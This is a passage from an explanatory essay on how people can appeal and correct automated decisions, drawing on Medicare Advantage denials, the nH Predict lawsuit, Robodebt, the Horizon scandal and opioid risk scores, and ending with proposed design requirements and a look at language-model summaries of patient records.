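| Refusals appealed | 11.5% | 18% |
| Appeals that succeeded | 80.7% | 95% |
| Refusals reversed on appeal, as a share of all refusals | 9.3% | 17% |

Appeals succeed less often in traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself. In 2022, people appealed 6.4% of its refusals and won 28.7% of those appeals. The comparison is rough because traditional Medicare requires advance approval for far fewer services.

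### Why the success rate isn't the error rate

It is tempting to conclude that insurers get four refusals in five wrong. But the success rate covers only the refusals that somebody appealed. The share of all refusals that would be reversed on review is

a × s + (1 − a) × u

Here a is the share of refusals that people appeal, s is the share of appeals that succeed, and u is the share of unappealed refusals that would have been reversed on appeal. KFF's figures give a and s, but nobody knows u. If u were zero, the share of all refusals that would be reversed if everyone appealed would be 0.115 × 0.807, or 9.3%. It would be 80.7% if unappealed refusals would have been reversed at the same rate as appealed ones, and 97.8% if all of them would have been reversed. The data are consistent with any figure from about 9% to 98%.

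Doctors probably appeal the cases they expect to win, which would make u lower than s. However, a patient may also abandon a strong case because she is too ill to appeal or can't wait for an answer. Comparing insurers doesn't settle whether u is lower. If people appealed only their best cases, the insurer with the lowest appeal rate might be expected to lose the largest share of appeals. Kaiser had the lowest appeal rate, at 1.6% of refusals, but appeals against it also had the lowest success rate, at 51%. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals, though, so its refusals may be unlike other insurers'.

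A successful appeal doesn't always mean that the first decision was a mistake. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked a document that the doctor later supplied. In a report quoted in AMA's *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage*, the inspector general cautiously concluded that some patients had at first been denied care they needed, and that the reversal rate "raises concerns about denials that were not appealed".

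### The nH Predict lawsuit

The best-known lawsuit over these refusals concerns nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. It estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital by comparing them with similar past patients. Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to Potter's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* (2026), UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and his family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died.

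Lokken's estate and other patients allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgement and threatened to fire employees who departed from its predictions. The company denies using the tool to decide coverage.

News stories and social media posts often give nH Predict a "90% error rate". Potter explains that this figure comes from the complaint, which based it on the share of *challenged* refusals that were reversed. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, so the true rate could be anywhere between 0.2% and almost 100%. The inspector general's data don't settle the true rate, but they give some reason for concern about naviHealth. According to the hospital association AHA, naviHealth processed half of all requests for nursing-facility admission and refused 14% of them, compared with 11% at insurers that did the work themselves. Insurers reversed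 97% of the naviHealth refusals that were appealed.

Patients normally have to finish Medicare's appeals process before they can sue. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) describes four levels: an independent review organisation, a second review by the same organisation, an administrative law judge, and the Medicare Appeals Council. None of the plaintiffs had completed all four. The judge let them sue anyway because they alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new refusal whenever a patient won, and that it paid the few claims that got near the final level, so that none reached a court. At that stage, he had to assume these allegations were true. He also reasoned that paying later couldn't make up for the injuries and deaths that the patients' families described.

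Federal law blocked five of the seven claims. The two that survived rest on UnitedHealth's promise in the insurance contract that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, but let the company withhold the source code, data and rules (*Order*, 2026). The order cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing suggests a link, but the company may have changed other things when it brought in naviHealth.

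The case is moving slowly. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask to sue on behalf of everyone affected. The case was expected to be ready for trial in December 2027, four years after it began. These dates may slip, because the US District Court for the District of Minnesota allowed UnitedHealth to amend its defence and invited both sides to propose later deadlines, according to its *Minute Entry* (2026) from 1 September. Bloomberg Law's *AI Class Action Against Humana Gets Federal Judge’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that a similar case against Humana, another large insurer, also survived an attempt to dismiss it. Neither court has decided whether software wrongly ended anybody's care.

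Each successful appeal helps one patient. The government doesn't collect appeals figures by type of service, so it can't use them to see whether, say, one insurer keeps losing over nursing care. It is testing more detailed reporting in 2026 and expects to extend it to all plans in 2027.

### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government accused hundreds of thousands of people of claiming too much in benefits, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt. Recipients had to report their earnings each fortnight to Centrelink, the agency that paid them. Centrelink took a person's annual income from tax records, usually spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with the earnings the person had reported.

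Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claimed benefits only in the other half, when she truthfully reported no income. Her annual income of A$26,000 averaged A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appeared to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight she claimed benefits. Her reports and the tax record were both accurate, but somebody drew a false conclusion from them, as with the prescriptions for Kathryn's dogs.

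Before Robodebt, Centrelink staff tended to ask employers for pay records when the two sets of figures disagreed. Under Robodebt, Centrelink wrote to the recipient and left her to explain the difference. If she no longer had payslips from years earlier, or had moved house and never saw the letter, Centrelink used the average to calculate a debt, and she had to show that she didn't owe it even though the government had never established that she did.

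A welfare recipient who disputed a Centrelink debt could ask for an internal review and then go to a tribunal. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaged income couldn't prove a debt and that the burden of proof was on Centrelink. The ruling freed one recipient from her debt. The government didn't appeal, but it didn't change the scheme either, and Centrelink kept sending the same letters. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so other recipients had no way to learn of the ruling and rely on it.

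The public ruling came 32 months later. Deanna Amato, with help from Victoria Legal Aid, had challenged her debt in the Federal Court. In November 2019 the government conceded that the debt had no lawful basis, only days after announcing that it would stop relying on averages alone.

In 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy approved the settlement of a class action, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth*. By his account the government had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The averages couldn't show who had been overpaid benefits, so all 433,000 were accused without proper evidence, though some probably had been overpaid.

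The eventual remedy was far broader than anything the tribunal had achieved. The government refunded even people who had never complained, and the settlement added A$112 million. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. Refunds can't undo the deaths of two young men who killed themselves while facing these debts, and whose mothers were heard by a royal commission that reported in 2023.

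### Horizon and the presumption about computers

Sub-postmasters run local branches of Britain's state-owned Post Office. From 1999 they kept their accounts on Horizon, a computer system built by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed more cash than a branch actually held, the Post Office demanded that the sub-postmaster make up the difference. It prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. They said they had taken nothing, and Post Office helpline staff told many of them that nobody else was having this problem.

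Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, had criticised the requirement as burdensome, and Parliament repealed it. Courts then used an older presumption that a machine was in working order unless there was evidence that it wasn't. A defendant who produced such evidence could still force the prosecution to prove that the computer was reliable.

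The presumption that a computer was working correctly saves time when nobody disputes a till receipt or a phone bill. It worked badly in the sub-postmasters' cases because they saw only their own branch's figures, while Fujitsu and the Post Office had the records of Horizon's bugs. Fujitsu's staff could also change branch accounts remotely, which most sub-postmasters didn't know. Before Seema Misra's trial in 2010, her lawyers repeatedly asked for more Horizon data. The jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and she went to prison while pregnant. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in April 2021.

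British courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon. The Post Office brought about 700 of the prosecutions, so the supposed victim also investigated the crime and decided what evidence to disclose. A judge could overrule the Post Office, but only if the defendant obtained evidence that the Post Office held.

Sub-postmasters made progress once they acted together. Alan Bates and 554 others sued the Post Office, and in December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls, and had. The ruling gave convicted sub-postmasters the evidence they had lacked, but they still had to appeal. By early 2024, courts had overturned only about 100 convictions. Some of the other convicted sub-postmasters had died or couldn't face another court, and many doubted they could appeal because they had pleaded guilty in the hope of avoiding prison.

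In January 2024 a television drama turned the convictions into a national scandal. That May, Parliament passed an Act that quashed most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland without anyone having to apply, and Scotland passed its own. The Westminster Act excluded convictions that the Court of Appeal had already upheld, and prosecutions by the Department for Work and Pensions, which handles benefits. The department had prosecuted about 100 sub-postmasters, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026), and in July 2026 critics were still accusing it of delay in reviewing their cases.

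The 2024 Act also left the presumption about computers in place. In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on changing it, then closed the consultation that April without committing to a new rule. Restoring the old requirement in full would force prosecutors to prove that machines are reliable even when no one doubts them. A narrower reform would require anyone relying on disputed software to disclose its known faults and error logs. That would have helped Misra far more than a general right to argue that the computer was wrong.

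No law requires a doctor to presume that a Narx Score is right. But if a doctor does, the patient can be in much the same position as a sub-postmaster, because she has to show that the score is wrong without being able to check the calculation.

### The limits of appealing one case at a time

An institution can concede to the people who fight hardest and carry on as before. The patients accuse UnitedHealth of doing this when it paid late-stage claims, and Centrelink did something similar by accepting its losses at the tribunal. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses 1,000 claims worth $10,000 each, and people appeal and win at the rates for all Medicare Advantage services. The insurer has to pay about 93 of the claims and keeps about $9.1 million, less the cost of handling the appeals. It has little financial reason to stop, even though more than 80% of appeals succeed.

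The people with the most at stake may also be the least able to appeal. The Medicare figures don't show how ill the people who appealed were, but someone just out of hospital with a broken leg would struggle to assemble medical records. Robodebt's use of averages fell hardest on people with irregular work, and people who moved often might not have known there was anything to dispute. A pain patient refused opioids may be in withdrawal when she has to make her case, and if her doctor has dropped her, she has also lost the person best able to explain her record.

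A Medicare Advantage insurer normally has 72 hours to decide an urgent appeal about future care and up to 30 days to decide a routine one. The urgent deadline is very fast by the standards of Robodebt or Horizon, but withdrawal from short-acting opioids can start within a day. A decision made at that deadline would come too late to prevent withdrawal unless the patient kept her existing prescription in the meantime.

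Individual appeals still achieve something. In 2024 they at least partly reversed about 380,000 Medicare Advantage refusals. Carney identified what was wrong with Robodebt in a ruling long before the government admitted it, but nobody with power over the scheme had to apply that ruling to the next case.

### How an opioid score differs

In the Australian and British cases, the accusations concerned past events, namely whether a student had earned the money and whether cash had gone missing, so better records could settle them. An ORS estimates risk. If a patient with a very high score never overdoses, that doesn't prove the score wrong, because nearly everyone with such a score survives. A reviewer would have to ask whether all the evidence justified refusing *this* patient. The Medicare appeals are a closer comparison because they also involve judging what care someone needs.

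The remedy is different too. A tribunal can cancel a debt, but a reviewer who told a doctor to disregard a score and reassess the patient generally couldn't make him prescribe. Either decision can also harm the patient. If Centrelink cancels a debt that somebody owed, the public loses some money, whereas a doctor who wrongly agrees to prescribe could contribute to a patient's death.

Putting things right for everyone affected would be much harder with opioid scores. Centrelink knew whom it had billed, and the courts had records of whom they had convicted, so both could find people who had never appealed. No one keeps an equivalent list of patients whom a doctor or pharmacist turned away because of a score. NarxCare's records could show who opened a patient's report, but not what happened next or why. If Bamboo Health found a serious error in its formula, it could recalculate the scores, but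 it would have no way to find the patients who had already lost their treatment.

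## Designing scores that can be questioned and corrected

Nobody can trace the patients a faulty opioid score has already harmed, so the score needs to expose mistakes while a clinician can still correct them. Designing such a score starts with the outcome developers choose for the model to predict, a choice that made a large difference in a study of knee pain.

### A model trained on patients' own reports

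Black Americans with osteoarthritis of the knee report more pain than other patients whose X-rays look equally bad. Radiologists rate the X-rays with the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, a scale from 0 to 4 that dates from the 1950s and was based on white British patients. Something outside the knee, such as stress, may make the pain worse, or the grade may miss damage that causes pain.

Stanford HAI's *A Better Measuring Stick* (2021) describes how the computer scientist Jure Leskovec and colleagues trained a neural network on knee X-rays to predict the pain each patient reported rather than the radiologist's grade. Patients' answers to questions about pain during everyday movements gave a score from 0 (the worst) to 100 (no problems). The researchers trained the model on data from 2,877 patients and tested it on 1,295 others.

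| Comparison | Racial gap in pain scores | Share of the gap accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 10.6 points | – |
| Patients with the same radiologist's grade | 9.7 points | 9% |
| Patients with the same prediction from the model | 6.1 points | 43% |

The model also accounted for more of the gaps in pain by income (32%, against 16% for the grade) and by education (30%, against 8%).

A model trained to copy the grades would, even at its best, miss whatever the grades miss. Training on patients' reports let the model pick up features associated with pain, even ones no radiologist had graded. The mix of patients also mattered. The model accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did when the researchers removed all Black patients from the training data, and an average of 4.9 times as much when they used equally large training sets that included Black patients.

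The model was much less useful for explaining one person's pain. Its predictions accounted for 16% of the variation in pain scores, compared with 10% for the grade. *An Algorithmic Approach to Understanding Osteoarthritic Knee Pain* (Hill, Byrum and colleagues, 2023) reported 14% for a similar model. That model's typical error was 15.7 points, compared with about 16.9 for guessing the average for every knee. In a test of identifying severe pain, defined as a score below 50, the model was right about 95.5% of the time but found only 4 of the 472 severely painful knees. Calling no knee severely painful would have been right slightly more often. Both studies used the same national collection of X-rays, so the second is only a partial replication.

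Brandon Hill and Peter Schilling, who both worked on the second study, later showed how misleading such results can be. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* reports that models trained on the same collection could "predict" whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. The models were probably picking up differences between clinics or X-ray machines, a problem known as shortcut learning. Leskovec's team had checked for shortcuts and found that their predictions still tracked pain within racial and income groups, with no sign that the model depended on images from one clinic. That makes a crude shortcut less likely, but Hill warns that a model prevented from using one shortcut will often learn another.

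Leskovec told Stanford HAI that "the pain is in the knee", which goes beyond the evidence. The team couldn't say which features of the X-ray the model used. In *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, Grote and Keeling (2022) point out that the team assumed a cause inside the knee without giving a causal explanation.

Opioid scores have a similar problem with their target. The ORS was trained on deaths, so its training data couldn't show when a refusal had left someone in withdrawal. Developers could follow patients after a doctor continues, reduces or stops their opioids, and record the pain, withdrawal and drug use they report as well as overdoses and deaths. This would help estimate the harm of refusing, but it would be hard to do well because doctors don't choose at random whose dose to cut. Patients would also have to trust that their answers couldn't be used to deny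 them a prescription, which the knee patients didn't have to worry about because they were talking to researchers.

It would be a serious misuse of a model like this to accuse a patient of exaggerating because she reports more pain than it predicts. The model leaves 84% of the variation unexplained, so a mismatch is almost no evidence of dishonesty.

### When a high score leads to a review

The strongest evidence for opioid scoring comes from the Veterans Health Administration (VHA). Its Stratification Tool for Opioid Risk Mitigation (STORM) uses a patient's health record, including mental illness, addiction and emergency visits, to estimate their chance of an overdose or suicide-related event in the next year. It displays this chance as a percentage, next to the patient's risk factors and suggested precautions. In 2018 the VHA ordered its medical centres to set up multidisciplinary teams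 to review the care of every patient STORM labelled "very high" risk. At first these were the top 1% of patients with opioid prescriptions, whose estimated risk was above 16.56%.

The VHA then extended the label to patients in the top 5%, whose risk was above 6.09%. It randomly assigned its 140 medical centres to make the change in either February or August 2019, so that every centre eventually made it (a stepped-wedge trial). In *Effect of a Predictive Analytics-Targeted Program in Patients on Opioids*, Strombotne, Legler and colleagues studied the 44,042 patients who fell between the two thresholds. Before their centre switched, these patients had a high score but no "very high" label and no compulsory review. The researchers followed them for up to 127 days.

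| Outcome | Before the switch | After the switch | Adjusted comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case review | 4.2% | 29.8% | Odds about five times as high |
| Precautions per patient | 2.65 | 2.99 | 0.5 more |
| Any of nine serious events | About 12% | About 12% | No clear difference |
| Death from any cause | 6.7% | 6.9% | Odds 22% lower |

The raw death rates are almost the same, and the benefit appears only after statistical adjustment. This kind of trial needs some adjustment, because patients in the second group entered later and death rates may change over time, but the result then depends on the adjustment being right. The researchers also added deaths as an exploratory outcome after the trial had started. The outcomes they originally planned to test, which included overdoses, falls and suicide-related events, did not improve. The researchers suggest that reviews may have led doctors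 to notice and record more of these events, whereas the VHA's records capture deaths with or without a review.

The reduction in deaths is also surprisingly large. If the odds fell by 22%, about 8.7% of patients would have died without the change, instead of 6.9%. Only about a quarter of the patients got a review because of the change. If those patients were at average risk, the reviews would have had to prevent about four in five of their deaths to explain the whole difference. That is hard to believe, because many of these veterans had cancer or heart failure. At the cautious end of the confidence interval, the odds fell by 6.5%, and the reviews would have had to prevent about a quarter of those deaths. The label may also have helped some patients who never got a full review, for instance by changing what their doctors prescribed.

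Whatever the true size of the benefit, the trial can't show that the score alone produced it. STORM scored patients in both groups, and only the label and the compulsory review varied. To test the score, the VHA would have to compare reviews of high scorers with the same number of reviews of patients chosen by a simpler measure, such as dose.

*Effect of a Veterans Health Administration mandate to case review patients* (2023), a second analysis of the trial, covers 28,251 patients newly diagnosed with opioid addiction during the trial. Their odds of dying within 90 days were 74% higher at centres that had extended the reviews. Among patients who had an opioid prescription before the diagnosis but not after it, the odds were almost six times those of the comparison group, with a plausible range of about two to nineteen times. The physician Darius Rastegar suggested that doctors may have stopped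 opioids too quickly, or that clinics lacked the resources to support newly diagnosed patients. The reviews may also have changed who got a diagnosis, which would make the groups hard to compare. Even so, an organisation copying STORM should have addiction treatment ready before it starts reviewing people.

It would also need enough staff. Extending the reviews to the top 5% strained clinicians at many centres, and most of the newly labelled patients had no recorded review. According to the *Protocol for evaluating the nationwide implementation of the VA Stratification Tool*, the VHA had warned a random half of its centres of extra oversight if they completed too few reviews. The warning made no clear difference.

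McElfresh and colleagues report that STORM's predictions are worse for veterans who are older, female or not white, and that by 2023 its developers had updated it only once, with data from 2014–2015. It is also not a system for contesting scores. The team reviews the patient's risk, prescriptions and precautions, but a patient could go through the whole process without anyone asking whether her record was right.

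### What frameworks for contestable AI require

In 2020 the ethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm set out four kinds of information patients need before they can contest an AI diagnosis: how the system uses their data, what biases it may have, how well it performs, and how work is divided between the system and the clinicians. Patients don't need to understand every step of the calculation, so developers have less to do than if they had to make the system fully explainable.

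Bamboo Health discloses most of how NarxCare uses a patient's data but gives patients little usable information about bias or accuracy. The division of work between the company and the clinician is even less clear, because each can attribute a refusal to the other.

A patient could have all this information and still be unable to change anything. In 2023, the design researcher Kars Alfrink and colleagues addressed this with a framework drawn from earlier work on building systems that respond to challenges. Besides explanations, it includes safeguards against harmful behaviour, controls that let people intervene in a decision, ways to request human review, and tools that let outsiders scrutinise the system. It also covers development practices, such as monitoring the system after launch. The framework is general, so someone still has to decide what a control or a review would mean in a pharmacy.

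Grote and Keeling argue that fairness should be judged by the final decision, which a clinician and an algorithm produce together, and that each should do the tasks it is suited to. An opioid score might reasonably flag records that deserve a closer look. It is unsuited to determining why a patient saw five doctors, because she and her clinicians have information the score doesn't include. This division of tasks fits Pozzi and Santoni de Sio's view that people need patients' knowledge to keep real control over medical AI.

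### Eight requirements for an opioid score

These ideas suggest eight practical requirements. Each has a cost, and people could abuse or evade all of them.

| Requirement | Main cost | Risk of abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the patient about the score | A few minutes, and some needless alarm | Staff use the score as a threat |
| Show her the inputs | A new display for patients | People who sell pills learn what to avoid |
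| Hear her before opening the score | An extra step at each visit | Clinicians enter a token note |
| Keep her explanation beside the number | Some loss of privacy | Clinicians word it to discredit her |
| Mark entries as explained and recalculate | Phone calls and new software | Corrupt prescribers clean up records |
| Give a written reason for refusing | A few minutes per refusal | Clinics use stock phrases |
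| Review the case before stopping treatment | Staff time | Patients sell the interim supply, or reviewers approve everything |
| Use upheld challenges to improve the model | Data collection and testing | The vendor drops a useful input because people complain about it |

Nobody appears to have tested this combination on an opioid score, so a state should try it in some clinics first and compare them with others.

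The clinic should tell the patient her score, and the risk it represents, before making a decision. "650 out of 999" will frighten her more than a chance of around one in 80. She should also see the prescriptions behind the score and how much the score would fall without each group of prescriptions. If the software has merged two people's records, showing her everything would reveal a stranger's prescriptions, so staff should first check any entries that came from a different linked record.

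The software could hide the score until the clinician has written a line about why the patient came and what she says she takes. That would limit anchoring on the score but could also lead clinicians to dismiss a real warning, so a dangerous combination, such as an opioid with a sedative from another doctor, should appear immediately. The clinician can see that combination in her prescriptions without the score.

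**Recording the explanation.** The patient's explanation should appear wherever the score does, including at the pharmacy. It should be in her own words, dated, and labeled to show whether anyone has checked it. The next pharmacist would respond very differently to "Patient claims the pills were for a dog" than to "Vet confirmed by phone, 3 March." The note should contain only what explains the record, because a pharmacist doesn't need to read about her divorce or other illnesses. A confirmed note would also give a doctor who fears an investigation evidence to cite.

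A clinician who has checked the explanation should be able to mark the entries it covers and get a recalculated score. If the example patient's doctors all worked at one practice, her score would fall from 632 to roughly 400. The screen should show both scores and the reason for the difference.

Nobody should delete a true entry. Kathryn's dogs did receive those drugs, and someone in her home could have taken them, so marking the entry "dispensed for an animal" is more accurate than removing it. To deter corruption, the software should record who made each mark, and doctors shouldn't be able to mark their own prescriptions without a second person's approval. State auditors could look into any clinic that marks far more entries than its neighbours do. Marking entries can't help a patient whose ORS comes from age and gender.

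A clinician who refuses to prescribe an opioid should have to record a reason beyond the score and the entries used to calculate it. "She takes a sedative from another doctor and doesn't want to stop" would qualify, and the patient could respond to it. The note should also state what would change the decision. Clinicians will be tempted to write "clinical judgement" every time, so a licensing board would need to read a sample of the notes.

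If a patient already takes opioids, her clinic should keep prescribing them until a second clinician has reviewed the case and heard from her, unless continuing would put her in immediate danger. The clinic could prescribe a week's supply at a time to limit how much anyone could sell. Experience with STORM suggests requiring reviews only for patients who are about to lose treatment, since requiring them much more widely may only create a backlog. The reviewer should also be able to arrange addiction treatment, given the deaths among newly diagnosed veterans.

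A pharmacist can't continue a prescription on her own. She could call the prescriber and, where the law allows, supply part of it while she waits for an answer.

If many successful challenges involve doctors at the same address, the vendor should change the formula to count those doctors as one prescriber, which would also help patients who never complained. But the people who challenge a score may be healthier or more confident than those who don't, so correcting the model only from their cases could leave it inaccurate for everyone else. Reviewers should therefore also examine a random sample of unchallenged refusals to estimate how many a review would have reversed, a number missing from the Medicare figures. The vendor should keep an input that attracts complaints if tests show that it helps predict harm.

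Someone has to be responsible for collecting these cases. *Are Treatment Services Ready for the Use of Big Data Analytics* calls for compulsory reporting of errors by such tools, but notes that nobody has settled whether the manufacturer or an independent regulator should be accountable for detecting them. For NarxCare, the states have the most obvious means of enforcement because they hold the data and sign the contracts. Buonora and colleagues want states to demand transparency and outside validation before signing, and they want a warning beside any score the FDA hasn't approved. A state could write all eight requirements into its next contract and its rules for users without waiting for the FDA.

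### Language models and the patient's account

A patient's explanation may be buried in years of notes, where a busy pharmacist will never find it. A large language model could search the notes and find the record of the vet's phone call in seconds. It could also help a patient who struggles with English write a clear statement. Both uses would help the next clinician know more of what the patient has said.

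Summaries can widen the gap if they leave things out. In 2025 Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics tested this with the care records of 617 older people. He had language models summarise two versions of each record that differed only in the person's gender. Summaries from Google's Gemma put more emphasis on men's physical and mental health problems and more often played down women's needs. Those from Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference. Both models date from 2024 and newer ones may behave differently, but a hospital can't assume one model is fair because another was. It can test its own software the same way, by changing the gender, race or diagnosis in a record and comparing the summaries.

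Omissions are especially hard to catch in an opioid dispute. The summary "patient disputes her score" would be accurate for Kathryn but would omit her explanation about the dogs, the only part that could change anyone's mind. The patient should therefore be able to see and correct the summary, and the clinician should be able to open her original words with one click.

Asking a language model to judge whether a patient is telling the truth would be much worse. Developers would need examples of honest and dishonest patients to train or test it, and the easiest labels to get are doctors' notes about whom they believed. A model trained on those notes would reproduce the doctors' prejudices, just as a model trained on the old knee grades would miss what the grades miss. It could also rely on shortcuts, such as which clinic wrote the note. The next doctor would then see a second score that the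 patient couldn't challenge.
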